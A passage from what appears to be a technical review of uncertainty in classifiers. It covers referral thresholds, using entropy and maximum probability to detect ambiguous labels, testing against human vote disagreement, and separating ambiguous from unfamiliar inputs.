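| Photograph | Cost of "cat" | Cost of the other animal's name | Cost of referral | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
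| 0.6 cat, 0.4 dog | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.45 | Answer "cat" |
| 0.6 cat, 0.4 horse | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.45 | Refer |

If the cost of referral were 0.7 instead, the best action for the second photograph would be to answer "horse", even though "cat" is more likely. Unequal costs can therefore change which answer is best, as well as whether to refer.

Small probabilities also matter more when some mistakes are worse than others. Someone protecting hens might assign a loss of 10 to missing a fox and 1 to any other mistake. Output B gives "fox" a probability of only 0.1, but this adds 1.0 to the expected loss of answering "cat", for a total of 1.3. When assigning a loss to every mistake is too hard, flagging every photograph with a fox probability above a few per cent is a good substitute.

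### Setting the threshold on held-out data

The examples used to set a threshold should resemble the data the classifier will see and should not come from the network's training data. If the referral cost c is known, Chow's rule gives the threshold directly, and the held-out examples are used to check it. When c is 0.45, the threshold is 0.55, and predictions with a maximum probability near 0.55 should be right about 55% of the time. If they are right only 45% of the time, the threshold should move up to the point where the accuracy of nearby predictions reaches 55%.

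The harm from an error and the burden of a referral are often hard to quantify, though. Franc and colleagues mention cases in which the two have different units, as when an error harms a patient and a referral takes up a doctor's time. We can instead set a target error rate. We sort the held-out examples from most to least certain and accept as many as we can while the error rate among the accepted examples stays below the target.

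A threshold can meet the target accuracy on a small sample by luck. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 300 accepted examples would contain no errors about 5% of the time. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) describes an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv that accounts for this by choosing a threshold that meets the target accuracy with a stated level of statistical confidence.

Another option is to set the threshold by how many photographs someone can review. If the garden camera takes 10,000 photographs a month and someone has time to check 500, we can flag the most uncertain 5%. With 2,000 held-out photographs, the threshold is the score of the 100th most uncertain one. Because the sample is random, the true share flagged will probably be between 4% and 6%. This method needs no labels, so it is easy to repeat on recent photographs when the seasons change and more of them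 are dark.

Franc and colleagues prove that the same strategy is optimal whether the user sets a penalty for each referral, a target error rate or a review budget. The strategy is to rank inputs by expected loss and refer those above a threshold, choosing randomly between inputs exactly at the threshold if necessary. Only the position of the threshold differs, so a review budget implies a penalty for each referral. If the budget puts the threshold at a maximum probability of 0.7, the prediction for the last photograph checked has a 30% chance of being wrong, and checking it makes sense only if a check is less than 0.3 times as bad as an error.

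None of these methods defines how much ambiguity is enough to flag. To decide that, we need several independent labels for each of perhaps a few hundred held-out inputs. We first decide how much disagreement counts as ambiguous, for example fewer than 80% of annotators choosing the same label. We then choose the threshold that best balances missed ambiguous inputs against unnecessary flags. We can set this threshold on entropy, maximum probability or the Gini score.

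Retraining the classifier, recalibrating it, or changing its list of classes changes its scores. The threshold should then be set again, even if accuracy has stayed the same.

### What to do with a flagged input

Chow's rule uses a fixed penalty for referral, which makes sense if the reviewer is always right. But a reviewer who sees only the same dusk picture will also be wrong at least 40% of the time. The expected loss from referral is then at least 0.4 plus a penalty for the reviewer's time, which is more than the expected loss of 0.4 from answering "cat".

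Referring an ambiguous input therefore helps only if the reviewer has information that the classifier lacks, such as a sound recording. An expert can also help when the picture is clear but the classifier has learned too little. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the penalty for referral can vary between inputs, so it can be higher for photographs that an expert could not identify either. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, suggests handing doubtful predictions to a person or to a back-up system with other sensors. Other sensors are the better choice if the first one did not record enough.

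Adding annotators can help measure the ambiguity but may not settle the label. If 60% of people see a cat in a photograph and 40% see a dog, a majority of five annotators will choose "dog" 32% of the time. The votes are still worth collecting as a soft label for training or testing.

The classifier can also give a set of labels, such as the smallest set with a total probability of at least 0.95. For A and C, this set is cat and dog, which is useful. For B, it contains all five animals, which gives the user almost no information. Entropy helps in deciding whether to give a set because it is much higher for B than for A or C, while maximum probability is the same for B and C.

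Reporting the whole distribution leaves the decision to the user, which is best when the same mistake matters more to some users than to others. A hen keeper and a deer researcher can act differently on the same photograph. Reporting the distribution, like using entropy, requires every class probability to be reliable.

### Choosing inputs to label

Sending the most uncertain inputs to annotators is called uncertainty sampling. It is the simplest form of active learning, which aims to train a classifier with fewer labels, but it can waste labels on ambiguous inputs. If a picture taken at dusk looks equally like a cat and a dog, another label will not make similar pictures any clearer, so uncertainty sampling will keep choosing them.

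Suppose two models give these predictions for two photographs:

| Photograph | Model 1 (cat, dog) | Model 2 (cat, dog) | Average | Entropy of the average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk picture | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Unusual breed | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.99 |

Entropy and maximum probability both rank the dusk picture first. But the models already make similar predictions for that picture, while a label for the unusual breed would show which model's prediction is closer to the truth.

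Hofman and colleagues therefore select inputs by epistemic uncertainty. Their zero-one version takes each model's highest probability, subtracts the probability that model gives to the ensemble's predicted class, and averages the results. The average is 0 for the dusk picture. For the unusual breed, the ensemble predicts "cat", so the first model contributes 0 and the second contributes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, for an average of 0.3. In experiments on handwritten digits and medical images, using predictions from Monte Carlo dropout, this measure reached low error rates with fewer labels than the versions based on log loss and Brier loss.

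Those experiments judged the classifiers by their errors, which suits a measure that counts only disagreement about the top class. If one model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55 and another gives it 0.95, the measure is zero, although the models disagree about how ambiguous the photograph is. Someone training a classifier to detect ambiguity would want labels for that photograph, and mutual information is better for finding it. They might also collect several labels for each dusk picture, because the classifier has to learn how the labels split.

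### Predicting errors

Corbière criticises both numbers as ways of predicting a classifier's mistakes. Maximum probability is often high even for wrong predictions, because it is always the largest entry. Entropy doesn't depend on which class has which probability. If the first of two classes is the true one, a correct prediction of (0.65, 0.35) and a wrong prediction of (0.35, 0.65) have the same entropy.

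The second objection applies equally to maximum probability, which is 0.65 in both cases. The overlap between right and wrong predictions, which is the first objection, is partly unavoidable. Even if every probability is exactly right, 40% of the predictions with a maximum of 0.6 will be wrong.

Corbière proposes using the probability that the classifier gives to the true class as the confidence score. The prediction must be right if this probability is above 0.5 and wrong if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The true class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so a second network, ConfidNet, learns to estimate this probability from the classifier's internal features.

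ConfidNet separated right from wrong predictions slightly better than maximum probability did. The AUROC rose from 0.97 to 0.98 for a small network on handwritten digits and from 0.86 to 0.87 on CIFAR-100. The experiments also included entropy, but computed it from the average of 100 dropout passes, so they don't directly compare entropy and maximum probability from a single pass.

The improvement must come from correcting wrong probabilities. Suppose the classifier correctly predicts 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog for every dusk picture. It then gives the true class a probability of 0.6 in 60% of cases and 0.4 in the rest, which averages 0.52. ConfidNet trains on squared error, so 0.52 is the best estimate it can give if it can't tell the pictures apart. This is one minus the Gini score, which we can already compute from the prediction without ConfidNet.

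Classifiers make some mistakes on clear inputs, so a better error detector is not necessarily a better ambiguity detector. If a second network learns to recognise these mistakes, it could get better at predicting errors, but its flags could become less useful for finding ambiguous labels.

### Ambiguous physiotherapy exercises

*Representing and Detecting Label Ambiguity in IMU-Based Exercise Evaluation* (Spilz, Oppel and Munz, 2026) uses entropy to decide whether one class or several apply to a physiotherapy exercise. Patients exercise at home wearing motion sensors, and a classifier assigns each repetition to a class, such as a score from 1 to 3 for a deep squat. Some repetitions fall between two classes. If the system always reports only one, two almost identical squats can get different scores, which looks arbitrary to the patient.

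Spilz and colleagues simulated 100 raters to obtain soft labels without hundreds of human ratings. The raters applied the same rules with slightly different limits, for example on the angle of the thigh. The share of raters who chose each category became the label distribution. They trained one network on these distributions and another on only the most common category. They counted a repetition as ambiguous if the entropy of its label distribution was above a threshold, and a network flagged the repetition if the entropy of the network's prediction was above the same threshold.

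The comparison covered four exercises, with about 600 to 760 repetitions each. At thresholds between about 0.05 and 1 bit, the network trained on distributions was clearly better than the other network at finding ambiguous repetitions in all four. It also identified the two competing categories more reliably and was at least as accurate at naming the most likely category.

Spilz and colleagues found no established entropy threshold. They used 0.47 bits, the entropy of probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, in some analyses, but the best value differed between exercises. They recommend setting a separate, low threshold for each exercise. In the squat, the entropy doubled as the thigh angle changed from 48 to 52 degrees, a difference an observer would barely notice. Both squats are close to the limit, but a high threshold could flag only one.

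The test scores are weaker support for a low threshold, because almost every repetition counts as ambiguous when the threshold is near zero, and a network can then score nearly perfectly by flagging everything. The threshold also depends on how much the simulated raters differ, which the researchers chose by judgement. They checked the simulated distributions against real squats that three to five people had scored. Even a threshold of 0.25 bits missed more than half of the squats on which people disagreed when the simulated variation was halved, but a threshold of 0.5 bits still caught over 90% when the variation was doubled.

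The human raters agreed on most of the repetitions that the simulated distributions marked as ambiguous. At low thresholds, they disagreed on fewer than 30% of them. Spilz and colleagues suggest that raters can agree on a score and still find the repetition borderline. The small number of raters probably also contributes, since a few people can easily miss a less common answer. If the true split is 90% to 10%, which has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, even five raters will all agree 59% of the time. Even a perfect label distribution would therefore appear to produce many false flags at a threshold of 0.47 bits.

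For a flagged repetition, the proposed system reports the two most likely categories instead of one. This works for a squat that falls between scores of 1 and 2, but it would leave out a category if three were plausible. Spilz and colleagues suggest adding higher entropy thresholds to detect such cases. With three categories, an entropy above 1 bit guarantees that all three have nonzero probability, because the entropy of two categories cannot exceed 1 bit.

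## Testing flags against human disagreement

We can test whether flagged inputs are ambiguous by asking several people to label each one and measuring how often they disagree. Maximum probability and entropy do almost equally well in these tests, though the results depend heavily on the data. Both separate computer-generated ambiguous images from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but their correlation with human disagreement about real photographs is weak to moderate. Labeling mistakes explain part of this gap, because one careless label can make a clear photograph look ambiguous.

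### Datasets with several votes per item

CIFAR-10H contains people's votes on the class of each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 votes, between 47 and 63 per image, for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of everyday objects. The images are ambiguous to anyone who has only the small version, but a higher-resolution copy would often remove the ambiguity.

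In *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked ten people to choose one of eight emotions for each face in FER+, a set of small greyscale images. They then checked how often the majority choice of a smaller group matched that of all ten. The two matched 46% of the time with three people, 67% with five and over 80% with seven. Groups of other people would probably match less often, because the smaller groups were drawn from the ten and their votes counted towards both majorities.

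ImageNet-ReaL is a relabelled version of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) sent 24,889 of these images to human raters. Five raters saw each image with up to eight candidate labels and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each label. The remaining images kept their original label because all the models used to propose labels had predicted it. A study that counts these unrated images as unanimous will make models look better than they are, because nobody checked whether people disagreed about them.

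An ImageNet picture often has several labels because it contains several objects. About 29% of the relabelled images contain more than one object or belong to a class that ImageNet lists twice, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Volkov, Kisel and colleagues later relabelled the validation images more thoroughly and found that a third need several labels and about 12% of the original labels are wrong (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026). A person who sees a keyboard on a desk is sure of both objects, so the entropy of these labels partly measures how many objects the picture contains.

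Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, the sentence pairs from the section on training, in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They chose pairs on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed, so the dataset is good for studying degrees of disagreement but can't show how common disagreement is among ordinary sentence pairs.

### What a divided vote can mean

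People can disagree about a clear item because some of them are careless. Peterson and colleagues showed each participant an obvious image after every 20 ordinary ones and removed the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. Nie and colleagues screened more strictly, with an entry test that about 40% of their workers failed and later checks that blocked about 14%. Even so, their workers' average accuracy levelled off at around 92% on check items for which more than 95% of earlier annotators had chosen the same label. At that accuracy, at least one of ten annotators would choose a different label for a clear item 57% of the time.

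Careful annotators may not know the answer. Beyer and colleagues found that raters often make mistakes on closely related animal classes, so they counted the original label, which drew on expert websites, as a sixth vote for animals. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) lists a ChaosNLI pair about a woman who "crafts a design on a loom". Asked whether this implies that she is sewing, 35 people said yes, 34 said the two statements contradict each other and 31 said neither. Weaving isn't sewing, so some of this disagreement may be ignorance. Whether such disagreement counts as ambiguity depends on whether we want to predict people's answers or the facts.

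Baan and colleagues also warn that one set of votes can mix several populations. For example, British annotators might label a photograph "elk" and American annotators "moose", all with certainty. The vote entropy would be high, but knowing where each annotator lives would remove nearly all of it.

### Sampling error in vote entropy

A small group of annotators can easily miss a less common answer. If 90% of people would choose one label for an item and 10% another (0.47 bits of entropy), the chance that n annotators all choose the first label is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% for ten. The table compares this with the opposite problem, in which a clear item looks divided because 2% of votes are mistakes.

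| Annotators | Chance that the 90/10 item looks unanimous | Average vote entropy of the 90/10 item (bits) | Chance that a clear item looks divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 0.25 | 6% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.38 | 18% |
| 51 | 0.5% | 0.45 | 64% |
| 100 | below 0.01% | 0.46 | 87% |

More annotators bring the average vote entropy closer to the true value, but they also make it more likely that at least one of them makes a mistake. For a dataset with many votes per item, a minimum share of dissenting votes is therefore a better definition of ambiguity than "at least one person disagreed".

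In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 sentence pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy of the new labels was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the ChaosNLI pairs from the same source. The unanimous pairs were therefore clearer on average, but either many of them were not completely clear or the new annotators made some mistakes.

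### Rank correlation and AUROC

To compute a rank correlation, we rank the items once by the classifier's uncertainty score and once by vote entropy, then correlate the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. Ties in vote entropy are common when there are few annotators. For example, ten votes split between two labels can produce only six different entropies.

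AUROC needs two groups, such as divided and unanimous items, and the order of items within each group has no effect on it.

Rank correlation can make a good ambiguity detector look weak. Suppose 10% of a set of photographs are truly ambiguous and the rest are clear, with vote entropies that differ only because annotators make random slips. A score that ranks all the ambiguous photographs above the clear ones, and orders the ambiguous ones perfectly, has an AUROC of 1. Its rank correlation with vote entropy is only about 0.27 (1 − 0.9³), because no score can predict which clear photographs annotators will mislabel by accident. If 30% of the photographs were ambiguous, the correlation would be about 0.66.

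### Generated digits and clothing

Existing test sets contain few strongly ambiguous images, so Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, generated some using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. For each pair of classes, such as the digits 0 and 7, they trained autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. The training kept the numbers for the two classes in separate regions with a gap between them. Images built from numbers in the gap have features of both classes.

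Another part of the network estimated the probability of each class. Weiss and colleagues kept test images only if the two probabilities differed by at most 0.25, so the least ambiguous image had probabilities of about 0.62 and 0.38 and an entropy of 0.95 bits. They generated 20,000 training and 10,000 test images for each collection.

They then trained four kinds of network on a mix of ordinary and generated images, so that the ambiguous test images would not also be unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC of 16 scores for separating generated test images from ordinary ones.

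| Score | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Entropy | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Gini score | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Margin | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Dropout: maximum of the mean | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Dropout: entropy of the mean | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Dropout: mutual information | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Dropout: share of passes that disagree with the most common answer | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Ensemble of 20: maximum of the mean | 0.97 | 0.90 |
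| Ensemble of 20: entropy of the mean | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Ensemble of 20: mutual information | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Dissector (checks the answer against the network's earlier layers) | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Distance from training data, three versions (DSA, MDSA, LSA) | 0.48, 0.31, 0.17 | 0.31, 0.32, 0.16 |

Entropy beat maximum probability by only 0.01 on each collection, and twenty networks did no better than one. Mutual information did worse, which is expected if it measures disagreement between models instead of ambiguity. The last four scores detect unfamiliar inputs, but the images in this test were familiar. Those scores did much better on tests with unfamiliar images.

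Networks trained on ambiguous images gave the two highest probabilities to the right pair of classes for 95% of the ambiguous digits and 87% of the ambiguous clothing, compared with 32% and 14% for networks trained only on ordinary images. The networks trained only on ordinary images still had much higher average entropy on ambiguous digits than on ordinary ones (0.73 against 0.10), so they were often uncertain about ambiguous digits even when they favored the wrong pair of classes.

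Weiss and colleagues also looked for ambiguity in the ordinary MNIST test set. They examined the 300 images, out of 10,000, with the highest entropy under a standard classifier and judged only 18 of them potentially ambiguous. The other 282 included invalid digits and clear digits that the classifier had failed to recognise with confidence.

The count of 18 depends on the researchers' judgement, and a larger group would probably have found more. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked an average of six people about each of roughly 3,000 MNIST images, many of them hard. The answers varied on 40% of the images. However, the annotators had to say "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9, which makes disagreement more likely than if they had given a single answer.

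### Base rates

Even a good score can produce mostly wrong flags if few inputs are ambiguous. If 5% of 10,000 photographs are ambiguous, and a score flags 90% of the ambiguous ones and 10% of the clear ones, it flags 450 ambiguous photographs and 950 clear ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ambiguous photographs | 450 | 50 |
| 9,500 clear photographs | 950 | 8,550 |

Only 450 of the 1,400 flags, or 32%, are correct. If half the photographs were ambiguous, 90% of the flags would be correct with the same score and threshold. AUROC would be the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common ambiguous inputs are. For 90% of the flags to be correct when 5% of photographs are ambiguous, the score could flag only about 0.5% of the clear ones.

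Flags can save work even when most of them are wrong. Someone who checks the 1,400 flagged photographs finds 450 ambiguous ones, while 1,400 photographs chosen at random would contain about 70.

Base rates could also explain the result on ordinary MNIST. If the test set contained 20 ambiguous digits and 18 of them were among the 300 digits with the highest entropy, flagging those 300 would catch 90% of the ambiguous digits and only 2.8% of the others. That is much better than the score in the example, but only 6% of the flags would be correct. We don't know how many ambiguous digits had lower entropy, because Weiss and colleagues inspected only the top 300.

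### Eight vision models on real images

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared model uncertainty with human votes on CIFAR-10H and the FER+ test set. They fine-tuned eight pretrained networks from three families, using one label per training image, which was the original label for CIFAR-10 and the majority vote for FER+. The table shows rank correlations between model uncertainty and vote entropy, with maximum probability reversed so that higher values mean less certainty.

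| Dataset | Maximum probability: range (average) | Entropy: range (average) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.24–0.35 (0.31) | 0.24–0.35 (0.31) |
| FER+ | 0.41–0.55 (0.46) | 0.42–0.55 (0.46) |

The two correlations never differed by more than 0.01 for the same network, so there is no reason here to prefer either measure. The correlations are close to the 0.37 to 0.46 that Mucsányi and colleagues found on ImageNet. Averaging the entropies of all eight networks raised the correlation to 0.36 on CIFAR-10H and 0.57 on FER+.

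Singh and Pakrashi also counted how often the annotators and the networks each agreed among themselves.

| Annotators | Networks' predicted classes | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | All agree | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| All agree | Differ | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Differ | All agree | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Differ | Differ | 13.9% | 38.5% |

They call the third row a critical failure because people see ambiguity in these images while the models "decide confidently". This seems much too strong for CIFAR-10H. Each image has about 51 votes, and one stray vote is enough to put an image in this row. If every image were clear and 2% of votes were mistakes, annotators would differ on 64% of the images, the same share as in the actual data.

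Slips can't explain all of the disagreement, because they would produce an average vote entropy of about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the actual average is 0.075. But Singh and Pakrashi report that most of the divided images fall well below that average. One dissenting vote in 51 gives 0.042 and two for the same label give 0.072, so most of the divided images probably have a single dissenter. The networks' shared answer was also correct for all but 8 of the 5,044 images in the third row. If many of these images were nearly evenly split, the networks should have missed the recorded label far more often.

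The FER+ figure is better evidence of missed ambiguity. With ten votes per image, mistakes at the same rate would cause disagreement on only 18% of clear images, but annotators disagreed on 72% of the images. Each dissenting vote is also a tenth of an image's votes instead of a fiftieth.

Networks can agree on a label without being confident in it, however. If eight networks all predicted "cat" with a maximum probability of 0.55, a threshold on any one of them would flag the image. Singh and Pakrashi therefore also examined images whose maximum probability, averaged over the networks, was above 0.95. These made up 84% of CIFAR-10H and 49% of FER+. Their average vote entropy was 0.057 and 0.156, which the researchers consider high because the networks almost never disagreed on these images. But vote entropy is 0.156 when just one annotator in ten disagrees with the rest. From the overall averages,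 we calculate that vote entropy below the threshold was about 0.17 on CIFAR-10H, three times as high as above it, and 0.33 on FER+, twice as high. Maximum probability separates more ambiguous images from less ambiguous ones on average, but many individual images fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

Singh and Pakrashi blame the weak correlations on training with one label per image, which fits the gains from soft labels described earlier. They also link the better results on FER+ to its majority-vote labels, but taking the majority discards information about disagreement. A likelier reason is that people disagree more about emotions, and to more varied degrees.

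### Why generated and real images give different results

The generated images are each split almost evenly between two classes, while most CIFAR-10H images with any disagreement have very little. Distinguishing evenly split images from clear ones is much easier than ranking thousands of nearly clear ones. The different metrics add to the contrast, because AUROC measures performance on the first task and rank correlation measures it on the second.

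The two studies also trained their networks differently. Weiss and colleagues used thousands of ambiguous images made by the same method as the test images, while Singh and Pakrashi used only one label per image, and nothing in their training identified an image as ambiguous.

Pavlovic and colleagues inspected the generated digits in Weiss's dataset and found that most combine about half of one digit's pixels with half of another's. These images don't look like ambiguous handwriting, and a network may find them easy to recognise because it has learned to detect the blending. Pavlovic and colleagues also found overlap between the training and test images, which would make the test even easier.

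Weiss and colleagues also took the labels for their images from a network, not from people. Pavlovic and colleagues tested this kind of label on another set of generated digits, made by Mukhoti and colleagues. When people labelled those digits, the most likely label changed for about 33% of them, compared with 3% for ordinary MNIST. For one of the networks, the correlation between its confidence and the share of annotators who felt unsure was only −0.10 when it was trained on the generated labels, compared with −0.72 when it was trained on human soft labels. An AUROC of 0.96 on generated images is therefore closer to an upper limit for real photographs than to a forecast.

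### The case against majority labels

In Kohli's experiment, checking calibration against majority labels favoured the wrong model. Baan and colleagues show an extreme case of the same problem, using a classifier that predicts the annotators' vote shares exactly. On the 1,514 ChaosNLI pairs from one source, its top class always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%. But its average maximum probability is only 75%, so its calibration error against majority labels is 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model with 74% accuracy, has a lower error of 0.14, or 0.03 after temperature scaling.

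The argument applies when the labels are people's opinions. The ordinary calibration check is valid if someone instead recorded which animal was actually in front of the camera.

Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare predictions with votes item by item:

- the entropy of the prediction minus the entropy of the votes
- whether the prediction and the votes put all the classes in the same order
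- the total variation distance between the predicted probabilities and the vote shares.

The entropy difference is the most direct test of entropy as a measure of ambiguity. But it is also zero when people are split evenly between cat and dog and the classifier is split evenly between cat and horse, an error that total variation distance detects.

Temperature scaling looked much less successful by these measures. It cut RoBERTa's calibration error by almost four fifths, but the average distance between its predictions and the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The average entropy difference went from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model went from too certain to too uncertain. Scaling produced fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

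To find out how small the errors could realistically be, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes for each pair and used the share of votes for each label as a prediction, then did the same with a second draw. The error distributions of these two sets of human predictions were almost the same, differing by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the rescaled model's differed from theirs by 0.45. The comparison slightly favours the human samples because their votes were also among the 100 used for scoring, but that can't account for such a large difference.

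### A testing procedure

The following test uses the garden camera from earlier sections, with 10,000 photographs a month and 500 flags.

1. Decide what counts as ambiguous before looking at the results. With 20 annotators and a 2% slip rate, a clear photograph gets three or more dissenting votes only 0.7% of the time, so three is a reasonable minimum. It catches 79% of photographs with a true 80/20 split but only 32% of those with a 90/10 split.

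2. Sample the flagged and unflagged photographs separately, at random within each group. Labelling only the flagged ones would show how many flags are correct but not how many ambiguous photographs the classifier missed.

3. Collect about 20 independent votes per photograph, without showing annotators the prediction or each other's answers. Mix in some obvious photographs to estimate the slip rate, and let annotators say that they don't recognise an animal or that there are two.

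4. Scale the counts back up to the full 10,000. Suppose 80 of 200 flagged photographs turn out to be ambiguous, and 8 of 400 unflagged ones. Then 40% of the flags are correct, which makes about 200 ambiguous photographs among the 500. The unflagged group has a rate of only 2%, but 2% of 9,500 is another 190, so the flags found about half of the total. Because that 2% comes from 8 photographs, it could easily be 1% or 4%, and the share found could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

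5. To compare maximum probability with entropy, set the two thresholds so that each flags 500 photographs, and collect votes on the photographs that only one of them flags. The rest can't show which is better.

6. Split each photograph's votes into two random halves and measure how well the entropy of one half predicts the entropy of the other. If the halves correlate at only 0.5, a classifier with a correlation of 0.4 is doing well.

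7. Look through the wrong flags. Clear photographs of common animals suggest that the classifier needs more training, and pictures unlike anything in the training data need a different detector. If the threshold changes as a result, test it again on photographs that played no part in choosing it.

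## Telling an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one

A spread-out prediction can mean that the label is ambiguous or that the classifier has seen too few similar inputs, and neither maximum probability nor entropy shows which. Also measuring how closely an input resembles the training data can separate many ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. This works very well when the unfamiliar inputs look nothing like the training data, but much less well when they resemble it.

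### Misleading spread and misleading confidence

A classifier can spread its prediction across several labels even when an input is clear, if the input is unfamiliar. The hairless cat described earlier, for example, got an even split between cat and dog. Training on more hairless cats would fix this.

A classifier can also be confident when it should not be. It might give "cat" a probability of 0.99 for a picture taken at dusk whose true label probabilities are 60% cat and 40% dog, or give "dog" 0.99 for a badger, which is not one of its classes. No reasonable threshold on maximum probability or entropy would flag either picture.

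The badger has no correct label among the five animals, so there is no true label distribution to compare the prediction with. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for inputs that could come from the same source as the training data. This is right for the badger but too strict for the hairless cat, because a person can easily check the cat's label.

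### How the predictions go wrong

A network produces scores for any input, however far from the training data. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) describes a proof by Hein and colleagues that multiplying an input by a large enough number can push the maximum probability close to 1 in networks built from ReLUs, common units that replace negative values with zero. This happens because the scores grow with the input and the gaps between them widen. If the scores behind output B (0.6 for cat and 0.1 for each other animal) grew tenfold, the cat's probability would exceed 0.9999999 without any new information about the animal.

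Pearce and colleagues consider this a poor guide to photographs, since pixels have a maximum brightness. In their experiments, unfamiliar pictures usually produced weaker internal signals than training pictures did. A network learns to respond to the features that distinguish its classes, and unfamiliar pictures contain few of them. Weaker signals bring the scores closer together, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. Pearce and colleagues also gave about 100 million random patterns to a network trained on tiny black-and-white digits. The patterns it classified most confidently had visible features of digits.

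Other models become uncertain far from the data. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, the October 2026 study with the three-class simulation described earlier, used a model whose scores become nearly equal there. Its entropy was therefore slightly higher at the far point, where the label is clear (0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1), than at the point where all three labels are mixed (0.92).

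To tell the two points apart, the study adds each one to the training data with a made-up label, retrains the classifier, and measures how much that label's probability rises, repeating this for every class. At the clear point, which had no training examples nearby, retraining could raise any label's probability to about 0.7. The combined score was 0.37 there and 0.17 at the mixed point. The method needs one retraining per class for every input. For images, the researchers made this practical by retraining only a small final part of the network.

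Different inputs can also have the same internal features, the numbers the last layer uses to compute its scores. If a badger and a dog have identical features, they get identical predictions, and no measure based on those features can tell them apart. Mukhoti and colleagues call this feature collapse.

Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each problem matters. They trained a network on each of five image datasets and tested whether its uncertainty scores could distinguish that dataset from the other four. They also measured feature density, which is high when an input's features are common in the training data.

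| Network | Maximum probability | Entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.877 | 0.884 | 0.926 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned on five other datasets | 0.990 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The numbers are average AUROCs. For the networks trained from scratch, density recovered 4.2 percentage points that entropy lost, so Pearce and colleagues attribute that loss to the softmax layer. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to overlapping features, though an imperfect density estimate could account for some of them. Pretraining nearly eliminated both problems, but the second set of tests was easy because the subjects were as different as flowers and satellite pictures. Entropy did at least as well as maximum probability on all ten datasets.

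The third problem affects familiar inputs. A classifier's decision boundary is where two classes tie for the highest probability. Weiss and colleagues point out that this boundary is a property of the model, whereas ambiguity depends on the task. In a well-trained classifier, the boundary between cats and dogs should run through pictures that could show either. If it runs through clear pictures of cats instead, those pictures get nearly even probabilities, and ambiguous pictures can get confident predictions. A familiarity check can't detect this, because the boundary may be in the wrong place even if the classifier was trained on many similar pictures.

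### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues propose Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), a four-step method that uses a single network to measure ambiguity by entropy and familiarity by feature density.

1. Train a classifier with cross-entropy, using a design that keeps different inputs apart. Residual connections add each block's input to its output, so less information gets lost. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can magnify small differences.
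2. Pass the training set through the finished network once and record the features. For each class c, calculate their mean μ_c and their covariance Σ_c, which describes how they spread around the mean.
3. Calculate the density of a new input's features z as q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c). Here N is the Gaussian density, and π_c is the share of training examples in class c.
4. If the density is low, treat the input as unfamiliar. If it is high, use the entropy to decide whether the input is ambiguous or clear.

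The design in the first step aims to keep the distance between two inputs' features within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs themselves. The lower limit prevents feature collapse, in which different inputs have the same features.

Density can't replace entropy, because clear and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities. The Gaussian model could also produce class probabilities, but Mukhoti and colleagues show that a model can fit the features well without giving calibrated probabilities, so they measure ambiguity from the softmax output. Temperature scaling can calibrate that output without changing the density.

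As printed, the paper's sample code marks inputs with high density as unfamiliar, when it should mark those with low density.

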